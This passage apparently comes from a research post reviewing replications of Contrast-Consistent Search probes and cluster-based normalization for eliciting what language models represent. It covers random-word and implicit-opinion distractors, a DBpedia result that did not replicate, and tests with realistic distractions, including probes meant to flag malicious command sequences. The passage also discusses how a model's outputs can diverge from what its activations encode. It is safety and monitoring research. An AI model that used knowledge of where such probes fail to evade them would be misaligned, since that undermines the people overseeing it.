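When random words are the distracting feature, cluster-based normalization lets CCS recover 61% of the gap between guessing and the supervised ceiling, up from 7%. The improvement is easy to interpret because, in plots of the activations, the first principal component corresponds to the random word before clustering and to the sentiment afterwards.

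Mistral-7B got 86% on IMDB with zero-shot prompting in the same format, better than either repaired probe. The random word can't have affected that figure, because it comes after the answer and the model processes text from left to right. But with Alice's opinion in the prompt, zero-shot accuracy was 59%, 18 points below CCS with cluster normalization.

The Alice results are harder to explain. Cluster normalization clearly helped CCS, but Laurito and colleagues may be wrong to attribute the improvement to the removal of Alice's opinion. They report that most of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B had close to 50% accuracy on the sentiment, but only a few followed her opinion. Most of the failed probes must therefore have been tracking something else, or nothing in particular. CRC-TPC barely changed, which suggests that Alice's opinion wasn't what held it back either.

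They also tested Gemma-7B, Phi-2, Phi-3, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model and from the last layer. In the random-word experiments, cluster normalization usually improved the unsupervised methods. In the experiments with Alice's opinion, the average improvement was smaller, partly because the opinion affected ordinary CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

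Phi-2 was an exception, as cluster normalization made its probes worse in the Alice experiment. The paper suggests that Phi-2 may just be a less capable model. That doesn't fit the paper's zero-shot results very well, because Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B answered less accurately than Phi-2 and didn't show the same problem. A better first step would be to check whether Phi-2's clusters follow the review's sentiment.

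### The DBpedia result that didn't replicate

Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the experiment with Alice's implicit opinion about companies on any of three models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes gave the correct topic with ordinary normalization, and none came close to the 0% accuracy on companies that would indicate a probe was following Alice's answers. CRC-TPC got 100% on both companies and other topics. The failure that cluster normalization was meant to fix never appeared, so the experiment can't show whether the method would have fixed it.

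They think the most likely reason is model size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, and a smaller model might not represent Alice's habit as clearly. Their zero-shot results make this explanation less convincing. The table shows how accuracy changed when the examples made Alice avoid companies.

| Model | Companies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% → 39% | 98% → 62% |
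| Llama-3-8B | 97% → 17% | 98% → 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% → 39% | 94% → 90% |

An accuracy of 17% means that Llama-3-8B usually gave Alice's wrong answer, so her habit influenced the outputs of even these small models. Model size could still affect how prominent the habit is at the probed layer. But layer depth differed too, since Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 and Laurito and colleagues used layer 24 of 32. Of the three models in the original experiment, only Chinchilla clearly showed the effect. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on all topics, and the probes on the ordinary T5 had mostly learned whether a passage was about a company.

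Mistral-7B's output was wrong on 61% of the company questions, while most of its CCS probes were right. This is rather good news for CCS itself, and looks like the case Burns and colleagues had hoped for. However, the question in the prompt is what Alice says, so a model that predicts her wrong answer is completing the text correctly. The gap between output and probe therefore needn't involve any false belief.

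### What the method stabilizes

Cluster normalization affects which feature an unsupervised probe finds. It doesn't make the CCS loss convex, so different seeds can still produce different probes, but it should reduce disagreement between seeds when the cause is a competing feature shared by both texts. Someone who wants to avoid random initialization can combine cluster normalization with CRC-TPC, which did slightly better than CCS on random words and eight points worse with Alice.

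Cluster-based normalization also does not make results independent of the prompt, as the CommonClaim experiment showed. Replicators should report the number and sizes of the clusters along with the usual results for several seeds and prompt wordings.

### Tests with more realistic distractions

Distractions in real data may not form clusters as tidy as those made by random words. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on less artificial examples, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset showed the model a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution and asked whether the first was better. They then added one of three distractions to a randomly chosen solution: a statement that a professor had given the same answer, a change in punctuation, or a change in tense.

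The professor lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, while punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 and tense by less than 2. An irrelevant feature therefore causes a problem only if it is prominent in the model's activations.

Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalization on the professor problems, and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA. This is the most important negative result for the method so far, although it comes from a single dataset. A plausible explanation, which could be tested by inspecting the clusters, is that they didn't separate the problems by which solution the professor supported. "Banana" is the same word in hundreds of prompts, but the professor's answer is a different number each time, and must be compared with both solutions to see which it supports. The averages may vary much more with the subject of the problem.

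Two other datasets had natural distractions. On the set of political claims, nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well. Prompting methods failed too, so replacing CCS with prompting would not easily solve the problem.

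On a dataset that mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, CCS separated the maths from the politics. Both texts in a pair share the same topic, and the two topics probably form clear clusters. Cluster normalization ought to do well on this dataset, but Canavan and colleagues didn't test it there.

They also varied the balance of the training set. When all the maths solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did considerably worse than with a balanced set, as expected, because centring should remove truth when every solution has the same truth value. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods surprisingly did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. The model may represent some incorrect solutions as much more wrong than others, while representing correct solutions as about equally right. Centring would then remove the average wrongness but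 leave the variation, which could still lie along the truth direction. They didn't test this explanation.

The other imbalance test, which was closer to a practical use, involved telling malicious sequences of ten computer commands from safe ones. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. At 99% and 100%, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on simple number comparisons reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 on the 8B model.

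Results were already poor with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to prominent irrelevant features such as answer length. The dataset even contained an unintended clue, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could have gained some accuracy just by detecting that model's style.
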